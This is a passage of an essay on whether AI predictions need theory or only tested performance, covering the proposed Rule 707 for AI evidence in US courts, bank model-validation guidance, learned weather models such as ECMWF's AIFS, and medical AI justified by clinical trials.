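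Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the term literally covers a computer printout. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice, a lawyers' group, worried about location data and surveillance footage, which courts now routinely admit. Others feared that only rich litigants could afford experts to analyze a complex system.

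NACDL (2026), the defence lawyers' national association, had a different concern. It objected that the rule explicitly envisages evidence without experts, which prosecutors might treat as an invitation to offer it. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this". Roth is right that leaving the rules alone doesn't prevent such evidence. But it may become more common once a rule explicitly envisages it, so the defence lawyers had good reason to want the text to require an expert.

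In May 2026 the committee produced a revised draft that largely satisfies them. Ordinarily, the side offering the evidence would have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A court could accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances". The draft also requires advance notice to the other side and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". Its definition still covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, which is wide enough that a points-based credit score might qualify.

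According to an accompanying note, judges should consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the output can be reproduced or audited. They should also consider whether independent evaluators have access to the system and whether the other side has learned enough about how and why it works.

The committee did not send this draft out for comment, preferring to hear from technology experts first. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it met again in Boston on 15 October 2026 and began with a panel on deepfakes, which raise the separate problem of fabricated evidence. Rule 707 is not in force, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE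 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

### Explanation or tested performance?

The draft note supports both answers. It first says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. It then says that an expert can overcome this problem by describing how developers trained the system and using validation studies to show a low error rate.

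Those who want an explanation of the mechanism can point to *Jackson*, where an expert's ignorance of how a score arose was enough to exclude the score. They can also point to cross-examination, where a lawyer can ask a fingerprint examiner which ridges matched and show the jury that one of them is a smudge, but can't question a network in the same way. In an article excerpted in the committee's agenda book, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney propose that an explanation for court should be faithful to what the system did, understandable, and detailed enough to justify the output. They think no expert can explain exactly how generative AI reaches its findings, so a court that required a full explanation of the mechanism would exclude those findings.

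Some argue that courts can admit a network's output if it has been tested well, even if nobody can explain how the network works. The *Daubert* factors include testing and error rates but not a known mechanism. The 2016 PCAST report on forensic science accepted black-box studies of human examiners, which measure how often examiners are right without looking at how they reach their conclusions, and it would be odd to demand more insight into a network than into a person. Doctors make a similar argument for treatments that work in trials for unknown reasons.

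Part of the disagreement comes from the word "explain". An expert might explain how a network computed a particular output, or why anyone should trust outputs of that kind. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, asks for the second kind of explanation in a memo to its members, where he comments on *Jackson* and *Weber* and writes that an opinion fails if the expert can't explain why the AI is reliable. Good test results can provide that explanation, but they can't show the steps that led from a particular blurred face to a name.

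Tested performance is the better reading of the rule as it stands, but it is demanding because the fourth condition requires a method to work on the facts of the case. A 0.1% miss rate on good portraits is weak evidence of how well a program will identify a hooded face filmed from above. Someone would have to test the same version of the program on similar images of known people, including people missing from the gallery, and then test how accurately the analyst chooses from the program's list of candidates. This is feasible for face recognition, though expensive.

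Scientific validity is much harder to test for a language model that reads a whole case file and names a culprit. Case files differ in so many ways that a judge would struggle to say which past cases are similar enough to count as tests, and in many past cases nobody knows for certain who was guilty. The judge would then have to rely more on the model's explanation, which might not give the real reason for its answer.

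## Bank supervision: when a model counts as conceptually sound

Unlike a trial court, which judges a method for a single case, a bank may run one model on a million loan applications. Its supervisors want it to examine the model before first using it and for as long as it is in use. Part of that examination is checking conceptual soundness, meaning whether the model's design suits its purpose. This is the closest bank supervision comes to requiring that a model be grounded in theory, and American supervisors loosened the wording in April 2026.

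### Why good results are not enough

A bank that starts using a new model for five-year loans has to wait years to find out who repays, and it keeps lending while it waits. Until then, it can only test the model on old loans, which it made under different economic conditions and perhaps different lending practices.

American subprime mortgages show how this can go wrong. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig fitted a default model to loans from a period when lenders sold few of their mortgages to investors. The model underestimated defaults in later years, when lenders sold many. Lenders who planned to sell a loan had less reason to collect information that investors would never see, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. The same figures on paper therefore no longer indicated the same risk of default.

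Tests on the older loans could not have revealed this problem. Someone who asked why the recorded figures predicted default might have noticed that they did so partly because loan officers had already turned away the worst risks.

### The three parts of validation

The current American guidance is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April jointly with two other bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The guidance divides validation into three parts.

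To check conceptual soundness, reviewers assess and document the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that developers ran. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened. For example, if a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, about 30 should have defaulted. Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in customers, products or markets have made the model less reliable. If they have, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.

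The agencies want these reviewers to have enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to report them, and enough influence to get the model changed. Validation normally comes before a model's first use, though the agencies accept exceptions for urgent business needs. A bank that buys a model from a vendor still needs to understand its design, even if the vendor keeps the code secret. Houston's school district did nothing comparable with the teacher ratings it bought from SAS.

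### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced guidance from 2011 known as SR 11-7, which had the same three parts. The differences that matter most for deep learning are:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused outputs | Adverse financial consequences associated with models |
| Theory | Banks should document the model's theory and logic, which published research and sound industry practice should generally support | Evaluating theoretical construction "may be important for some models"; interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others |
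| Review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |

Interpretability measures, such as Shapley values, show how a model uses its inputs. Benchmarking compares the model with other models. Under the 2011 wording, a bank with a neural network could cite plenty of published research on how such networks learn, but very little of it explains why borrowers default. Under the new wording, the bank can argue that theory is not the practical way to test its model.

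Under the agencies' current, narrower definition of model risk, a model that often refuses applicants who would have repaid may carry little risk, because each wrong refusal costs the bank only the profit on one loan. The bank could still be breaking fair-lending law.

The agencies also state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against banks that break the law or manage model risk so badly that it becomes an unsafe practice. SR 11-7 was also officially guidance, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule, according to a column in American Banker. The column predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their models.

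The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC (2026) linked the change to its efforts to reduce "unnecessary burden". The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) reports that many practitioners welcome the chance to concentrate on the models their businesses rely on for important decisions.

### Validating a neural network that predicts default

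SR 26-2 still covers neural networks that produce a number instead of text. Suppose a bank wants to use one to estimate the chance that an applicant will default within two years. All the figures in this example are invented.

The bank's records include 10,000 loans to people whose debt payments took less than 40% of their income, and 600 of them defaulted (6%). Another 1,000 loans went to people above 40%, and 40 of them defaulted (4%). The second group probably defaulted less often because loan officers approved heavily indebted people only if they had something else in their favour, such as large savings, which the records leave out. A network trained on these records would learn to favour people with heavy debts, and once it replaced the loan officers, nobody would be checking those people's savings.

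Economic reasoning suggests a constraint: if everything else stays the same, more debt should never lower the estimated risk, and more income should never raise it. Engineers can build this into the network. With debt measured as a share of income, a small constrained network computes the log-odds of default as:

s = c + Σ vₖ × max(0, aₖ × debt − bₖ × income + tₖ), where every aₖ, bₖ and vₖ is at least 0

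Each term in the sum is one hidden unit. If debt rises, the quantity inside each unit rises or stays the same, so no unit's output falls. The network then multiplies these outputs by numbers that are never negative, so the total can't fall. During training, the program sets a restricted number to zero if a correction would make it negative. The guarantee that more debt never lowers the total covers every possible applicant, including people unlike anyone in the data. Debt and income can still interact, because a high income can keep a unit at zero until debts become large.

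With this simple design, the score can rise faster as debt grows, but it can never rise quickly and then level off. Engineers who expect that pattern use more elaborate networks. They also have to choose the constraints carefully, because some plausible expectations are wrong. For example, people who use none of their available credit can be riskier than people who use a little, though a bank might expect lower use always to mean lower risk.

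The best constrained fit to the bank's data gives both debt groups the same default risk, 5.8% (640 defaults in 11,000 loans). The network no longer predicts lower risk for people with more debt, but 5.8% may still be far too low for heavily indebted people whom no loan officer has screened. Economic theory gave only the direction of debt's effect, so to estimate its size the bank needs the missing data on savings or the results of new loans.

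The bank next compares the network with a simpler model and tests both on later loans, two checks that the Federal Reserve and the other agencies list among the possible tests during development. It trains three models on loans from 2021 and 2022. It then measures how often each model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is chance:

| Model | Other loans from 2021–22 | Loans from 2024 |
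|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Unconstrained network | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Constrained network | 0.78 | 0.76 |

If the bank had tested only on loans from the same years, it would have picked the unconstrained network, which did worst on the later loans. The constrained network beats the scorecard in both columns, which gives the bank a reason to accept the extra complexity. Real results could easily differ. If the scorecard had come first on the 2024 loans, the bank would have had no good argument for using a network.

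A model can rank borrowers well and still get the level of risk wrong. Suppose the constrained network predicts 300 defaults among 10,000 loans from 2024, an average risk of 3%, and 450 occur. If defaults were independent, chance would typically move the total by about √(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 17, so a gap of 150 would be almost impossible. But a rise in unemployment affects many borrowers at once, so the reviewers have to find out whether the economy got worse or the network is missing something about the borrowers. All 10,000 loans went through the same economy, so they test the network under only one set of economic conditions. If 2024 was a good year, even perfect predictions would be little evidence of how well the network would predict defaults in the next recession.

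### Whether the new wording relaxes the requirement

The argument for the new wording starts with the fact that the old models had little basis in theory. No economic theory implies that the log-odds of default are a sum of points, as a scorecard assumes. Banks could defend scorecards under SR 11-7 largely because the industry had used them for decades. A strict demand for theory would therefore have protected familiar models more than well-founded ones, and a bank could have rejected the constrained network above even though it did better on later loans.

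However, interpretability measures can't replace theory. They can show that a network lowers its risk estimate for people with heavy debts, but not whether it should. To judge that, the reviewer needs an expectation about debt from another source. Google, which sells AI tools to banks, likewise argues in a paper that explainability may not be enough to establish that a whole model is sound, and concludes that testing outcomes should come first. Outcome testing suits fraud detection, where a bank may learn within weeks whether an alert was right, much better than it suits five-year loans.

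Benchmarking has a similar gap. An unconstrained scorecard trained on the same 11,000 loans would also count heavy debts in an applicant's favor, so its agreement with the network would falsely reassure the reviewers. A benchmark is more informative if it uses different data or assumptions.

These substitutes work well when reviewers combine them with economic expectations. A reviewer who plots how the unconstrained network responds to debt, and knows that the curve should not slope downwards, will quickly find the fault. On this reading, SR 26-2 makes the requirement workable, because a neural network can pass or fail it. But the agencies do not require the combination. They let each bank decide which models need a theoretical review, and they promise not to criticise a bank that ignores the guidance. A bank that produced Shapley plots without checking whether the patterns made sense would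 have had trouble defending itself under the 2011 text, but it now has an argument. This discretion weakened the requirement much more than the mention of interpretability and benchmarks did.

### The OCC's framework for language models

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which takes actions on its own. The agencies excluded both because they are new and changing rapidly, and say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for them. In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for public information on banks' use of AI. According to the column in American Banker, the old framework didn't fit language models, but removing it without a replacement is a risk.

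On 4 November 2026, the OCC (2026) published a partial replacement, a framework for its examiners (Bulletin 2026-54). Following an executive order, the OCC calls AI "super intelligence", but the term covers everything that federal law used to call artificial intelligence and doesn't imply superhuman ability. The framework applies to credit decisions, among other uses, and mainly concerns generative and agentic systems.

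Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows, with the system's technical sophistication mattering less. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. By that standard, a language model that decides on Ana's loan would need strong controls even if its prompt were simple.

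The framework is fairly weak on explanation. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explainability is one of several factors a bank could consider when it classifies a system's risk, including the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the decision. The OCC acknowledges that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain, but says that a bank's legal duties stay the same. In earlier testimony quoted in Compliance Chief 360's *Deputy*, OCC official Kevin Greenfield put it more strongly, calling it "critical" that bank staff can explain outcomes.

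The framework deals with varying outputs more directly. Morrison Foerster reports that banks may adapt the scope and frequency of validation to a system's non-determinism, and may set monitoring thresholds according to how much variation they expect. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. This could catch changes in a language model's individual answers that don't show up in its average accuracy. The range and rigour of testing may depend on how important the use is. But the framework does not specify how much variation is acceptable when the same applicant applies twice.

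The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess their own systems with it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework fails borrowers because it doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Evan LeFlore of Better Markets asks how a bank can call its processes credible if it can't explain a refusal. A colleague, Phillip Basil, adds that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate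 category of risk.

Basil has a point about the inconsistency. The OCC tells examiners that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, but the law firm's summary lists setting one as something a board may do. The complaint about refusals needs qualifying, because American lenders must already give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, whatever model they use. Better Markets also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would probably add more than the guarantee, because auditors could check whether the reasons are true.

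### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has taken a different approach. It published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027. It covers both banks and insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods, with no exception for generative AI. Institutions can scale their controls to each model's risk. In July, Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

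E-23 is also guidance, but OSFI expects institutions to follow it, while the American agencies have said they won't criticise banks that ignore theirs. A Canadian bank that wants to use a language model to assess loans will therefore have to validate it, and the methods that worked for the small network are harder to apply. When debt is its own numeric input, engineers can require that a score never falls as debt rises. They have no comparable way to constrain how a language model responds to a paragraph about someone's debts, though they can change the figures and check how the response changes.

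Testing on later data is also harder. If a language model is trained on text from 2026, that text may describe how the economy developed in 2024, so loans from 2024 are not a fair test of how well the model predicts. The bank would have to record the model's predictions for new applicants and wait to see who repays, and the vendor may retire the model before then.

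## Weather forecasts learned from data: prediction without physical equations

A weather centre finds out within days whether a forecast was right, while a bank may wait five years to find out whether its default model was. Forecasters also have well-tested physical equations, which lenders lack. Since about 2022, neural networks that contain none of these equations have competed with the models that solve them. Emergency services use forecasts to decide on evacuations, and grid operators use them to plan power supply, so this competition is a good test of whether a tool for high-impact decisions needs theory.

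The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves the national weather services of its member states, runs two kinds of model every day, one based on physical equations and the other learned from data.

### How the two kinds of forecast work

A physics-based forecast starts with observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft. These leave gaps, so a program blends them with a recent short forecast to produce an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere, called an analysis. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. Starting from the analysis, it uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate the state of each box a few minutes later, and repeats. Many clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas.

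A learned model replaces the equations with a network. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, describes ECMWF's version, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead:

x(t + 6 h) = f(x(t), x(t − 6 h))

The program then treats this prediction as the new present, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Errors can build up along the way, so ECMWF trains the network first on single steps and then on sequences of up to 72 hours. Once trained, networks like this run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the leading physics-based models, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*

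AIFS still depends on physics through its data. It learns mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by running its physics-based system on decades of observations. Where observations are sparse, ERA5 relies heavily on the physics model. AIFS also starts each forecast from a physics-based analysis. Its success therefore doesn't show that people could have forecast the weather this well without knowing the equations. ECMWF is developing a network that forecasts directly from observations, which would remove much of this dependence.

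Because AIFS starts its forecasts from analyses made by ECMWF's physics-based system, changes to that system can make the forecasts worse. In May 2026, ECMWF changed how the system represents sea ice and the ocean, which changed the analyses. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that when the existing AIFS started from the new analyses, its errors in near-surface temperature grew by up to 20%. Retraining it with five months of trial data from the new system helped, but *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still found temperature errors about 30% larger in the Arctic when forecasts were checked against the new analyses. When checked against Arctic observations, the learned ensemble was still generally more accurate than the physics model.

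### Scores in daily use

ECMWF began issuing single AIFS forecasts on 25 February 2025. On 1 July it added an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that AIFS beats the physics model on most measures, typically with errors 5–15% smaller. For rain, this gives half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS is also much better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but it tends to underestimate their strength.

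The physics model underestimated the highest temperatures in the record heatwaves of 2026, while short-range AIFS forecasts for places near London and Angers came closer to the observations. *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) calls this underestimation a long-standing fault. ECMWF has investigated it several times without finding a clear cause.

Strong winds are harder for AIFS. Two days before Storm Éowyn in January 2025, it located the strongest wind better than the physics model did, but Magnusson gives its forecast speed as 33 metres per second, compared with 46. AIFS also uses a coarser grid, at 31 km compared with the physics model's 9 km. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the physics model remains indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system.

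### Have the networks learned physics?

In 2025 AIFS began to forecast patches of rain far from any weather system. They kept appearing in the same places, including the Fens in England and a site in southern Mongolia. ECMWF says the false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. The network had learned to predict rain from soil moisture, although the main effect is that rain wets the soil. The fault appeared when an update to the physics-based system changed the soil moisture data. Engineers retrained the network with much less weight on soil moisture, and the corrected version went into use on 31 July (ECMWF, 2025).

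Researchers can look for such faults by giving a network conditions that never occur in its training data. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added artificial disturbances to average weather and used the result as the starting point for Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei. A strong enough area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane, but not when they set the humidity to zero. Hurricanes get their energy from moist air, so the network responded correctly to conditions outside its training data.

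Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) tested how a neural network responds to very small disturbances in its starting conditions. In physics-based simulations, such disturbances grow very quickly at first, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather (the "butterfly effect"). The network failed to reproduce this rapid growth, but it behaved much more realistically when the disturbances were about as large as the usual errors in an analysis.

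Sun and colleagues tested whether a network can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They trained Nvidia's FourCastNet network on different versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. To remove strong cyclones, they deleted every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), since lower pressure means a stronger storm. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also made a control version with a quarter removed at random and the strong storms kept. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 storms from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, the highest category, which they defined as below 970 hPa in ERA5.

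| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About as good |
| All strong tropical cyclones removed | Storms stop strengthening at about 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin only | Storms in that basin strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa, but the forecasts are less accurate than with all the data |

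Hurricane Lee shows how dangerous the third result could be. In 2023, its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day, but every forecast from the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken at first. Nothing in those forecasts indicated that they were wrong. These networks were also about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather worldwide, so the problem didn't show in their average scores either.

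More encouragingly, a network trained on strong storms in the Atlantic but not the western Pacific could still forecast some strong Pacific ones, because the same processes drive both. Storms outside the tropics did not help, even though many in the training data had equally low pressure. They get their energy from temperature contrasts instead of warm, moist air, so their winds and pressures are related differently.

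Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the forces on air circling a cyclone roughly balance:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

The left side is the inward pull from the pressure difference, where g is gravity, Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure and r is the distance from the centre. The right side is the outward push from the air's circular motion at speed V and from the Earth's rotation, represented by f. The balance holds in ERA5, but it failed in the networks' forecasts within about 200 km of the centre. Networks trained on all the data violated the balance about as badly as networks trained without strong cyclones, yet they forecast Category 5 storms far better. A forecast can therefore be useful without being physically consistent, and enforcing this balance might not have fixed the poor Category 5 forecasts from the networks trained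 without strong cyclones.

### Record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, April 2026) tested three leading networks on weather that broke local records. A record was any value that exceeded a place's 1979–2017 extreme for that month, which gave 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone, counting each grid point and time separately. The networks mostly forecast ordinary weather better than ECMWF's physics model, but the physics model forecast records better at almost every lead time. The networks predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short when records were broken by wider margins, as if the forecasts had a soft cap.

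Part of this may come from how developers trained the networks. Suppose a town has an 80% chance of 36°C and a 20% chance of 42°C, and its record is 40°C. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average, 37.2°C. Even if its probabilities were right, it would never forecast a record, and on record days its forecast would be 4.8 degrees too low. A single run of a physics model shows one possible future, so it would sometimes give 42°C.

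Averaging can't explain the whole result, though. If the physics model predicted one of the two futures at random, on record days it would be right 20% of the time and six degrees too low the other 80%. Its root-mean-square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, would be 5.4 degrees, larger than the network's 4.8. Yet in their study the physics model had the smaller errors.

The choice of reference data may explain more of the difference in errors between the networks and the physics model. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Beyond the record*. For heat and cold records, the networks had smaller errors when all models were scored against ERA5, but the physics model had smaller errors when they were scored against ECMWF's operational analyses. For wind records, the physics model had smaller errors with either reference.

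Newer networks produce ensembles, so researchers can measure how much probability they gave to a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Standard statistical corrections reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9–16%, but it then predicted about 1.4 times as many records as occurred, while WeatherNext 2 predicted nearly the right number.

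Van Velthoven and colleagues looked at even more extreme heat, at least two standard deviations beyond the old record. The networks' advantage in overall score grew, but only 28 such cases occurred over land in 2022, some probably from the same heatwaves. Much of the advantage came from fewer false alarms, since the physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times too often. Fewer false alarms are valuable because people stop responding to warnings that prove wrong, but on the 28 cases themselves, WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics ensemble.

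Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted cyclone locations better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. It still underestimated peak winds. After allowing for this, its winds and pressures varied together much as in the reference data, even though it was trained with each variable scored separately.

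These results weaken the claim that networks can't forecast beyond local records, but they don't contradict the cyclone experiment. A record temperature for Paris may be ordinary in Madrid, and global training data includes Madrid. Sun and colleagues set a much harder test by removing strong tropical cyclones from the training data worldwide.

### Coveney and Highfield's case for theory

Peter Coveney, a chemist at University College London, and Roger Highfield of London's Science Museum want AI to meet the standards of science. In *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Made More Scientific* (2024), they argued that AI often lacks reproducibility, transparency, objectivity and an understanding of mechanisms. They set out the argument in more detail in *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI* (2025).

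They argue that a network with billions of parameters can fit almost any relationship, so a good fit is weak evidence that it has found a real one. More data doesn't solve this, they say, because chance correlations multiply as datasets grow, and only the scientific method can separate them from meaningful ones. They cite an experiment in which a network learned to predict the orbits of planets but failed to apply Newton's law of gravity when researchers adapted it to related tasks. They also argue that a physics model is easier to improve because its parameters correspond to physical quantities, whereas nobody knows which weights to change when a network's prediction is uncertain.

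The false rain supports Coveney and Highfield's worry about accidental correlations. But ECMWF found the cause and fixed the problem within months, while the physics model's underestimation of extreme heat remains unexplained. Physically meaningful parameters evidently don't guarantee that anyone can find the cause of an error. Coveney and Highfield also write that AI can't forecast events beyond its training data. The cyclone experiment fits that claim, but it now seems too broad for heat.

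Others think a good enough record of predictions justifies using a model without a theory. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, suggest that an AI system may not need an explanation in ordinary language if its error on new cases stays acceptably low. They compare this to nuclear power plants, which politicians regulate without understanding the physics. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the plants' engineers do understand the physics, while nobody has a comparable theory of large networks.

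Weather forecasting is still about the best case for relying on results. ECMWF can compare its forecasts with measurements from all over the world every day, and forecasters have good reason to trust a network for ordinary weather if it has beaten the physics model for more than a year. But such a record doesn't show whether the network can forecast extreme storms. In the cyclone experiment, two networks had nearly the same average scores, but only one could forecast a Category 5 storm. Nguyen points out that the known regularities of deep learning mostly hold in closely related settings, whereas theories in the natural sciences hold far beyond the settings in which people developed them. The theory of gravity, for example, applies on Earth and also explains the Moon's orbit. A forecaster who relies on a network for unprecedented weather therefore needs a test designed for that purpose.

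### Combining physics with learning

Coveney and Highfield propose "Big AI", which would build physical laws into learned models and give their predictions reliable error margins. Weather centres already build simple physical constraints into learned models. ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, has final layers that keep its outputs within physical limits, so that rainfall, for example, can't be negative. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), these limits substantially improved its rain forecasts.

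NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues at Google published in 2024, solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for processes too small for its grid, such as clouds. The developers trained both parts together, so the network learned corrections that work with the equations. NeuralGCM matched leading models on forecasts of up to about two weeks, but its developers found that, despite the built-in equations, it did not extrapolate to a substantially different climate.

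ECMWF is developing a different hybrid, in which large-scale patterns from AIFS steer the physics-based ensemble. The physics model would then supply details that AIFS doesn't provide, such as daily maximum temperatures. ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* says the centre wants to combine the two approaches, not replace physics-based models.

Physics can also provide the missing training examples. One suggestion from Zhang and colleagues' project is to add simulated extremes to the training data (summarised in KIT, 2026). In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) show one way to create them. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. When they made small changes to the conditions before the hurricane, their model produced a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more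 than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. No such storm has been observed, so its credibility depends entirely on the model.

Making a model more physically realistic may not improve the scores that developers optimise. Clare and colleagues report that the 2026 version of AIFS represents the circulation of air between the tropics and subtropics much more realistically, but that this did not lead directly to better scores. A centre that judged its models only by average error would have had little reason to make this improvement.

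### What carries over to predictions about people

Coveney and Highfield accept that their approach needs well-understood equations and may struggle in economics and social systems, where such laws are unknown or poorly defined. Emmert-Streib and colleagues do not foresee a theory of society comparable to physics. A bank can build into its model the rule that more debt never lowers a borrower's risk, but that rule gives only the direction of the effect, whereas the equations of motion can be used to calculate how fast the air will move.

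A lender's track record is also weaker evidence than a weather centre's. A thermometer records the temperature whatever the forecast was, but a lender who refuses Ana never finds out whether she would have repaid. Being refused a loan or spending longer in prison can change what a person does next, whereas a forecast doesn't change the weather. An arrest record also measures crime much less directly than a thermometer measures temperature.

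The method of the cyclone experiment can also be applied to lending. A lender could train one model on past loans from all periods and another on the same loans without those from the last recession, then compare the two on recession loans held out from both. If the second model did much worse, the lender would know not to trust its current model in a new kind of downturn, even if that model's average scores were high.

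A good result would be harder to interpret. What FourCastNet learned about storms in one ocean applied in another because the storms worked the same way, and meteorologists could explain why storms outside the tropics were different. Lenders have no equally reliable way to tell whether the next recession will work like the last one. A forecaster who doubts AIFS's hurricane forecast can check the physics-based forecast for the same storm, but Ana's lender has no comparable way to check a prediction of whether she will repay.

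## Medical AI: clinical trials in place of explanations

Doctors regularly use treatments that nobody fully understands, and they justify this with randomised trials. In such a trial, researchers assign people by chance to get a treatment or not, then compare the two groups' outcomes. Some philosophers think a neural network should have to pass similar tests, and that doctors can then rely on it without an explanation. The best evidence for this view comes from a Swedish trial that compared breast screening with and without AI in more than 100,000 women.

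### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. But treatments with convincing theories behind them have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, and more of them got cancer and died than in the comparison group.

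London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. Doctors' own judgement also relies on associations they can't fully describe. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because a hospital that chose a less accurate model so that people could understand it would miss more diagnoses.

London wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, and wants trials that compare the system with normal care and measure outcomes that matter to patients.

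*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies computational reliabilism to medicine. This approach bases trust in an algorithm on its reliability. For example, staff can establish the reliability of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses by testing it against known answers and experimental data, checking that its results don't depend on quirks of the model, reviewing the track record of the methods behind it, and asking experts to assess it.

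Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. Doctors usually can't inspect the program that explains a network either, so they need a reason to trust the explanation too. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations, but it is much weaker against the readable models that Rudin recommends.

They also think a reliable result doesn't determine what a doctor should do. If a program correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately. Another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the prediction but weigh the risks differently.

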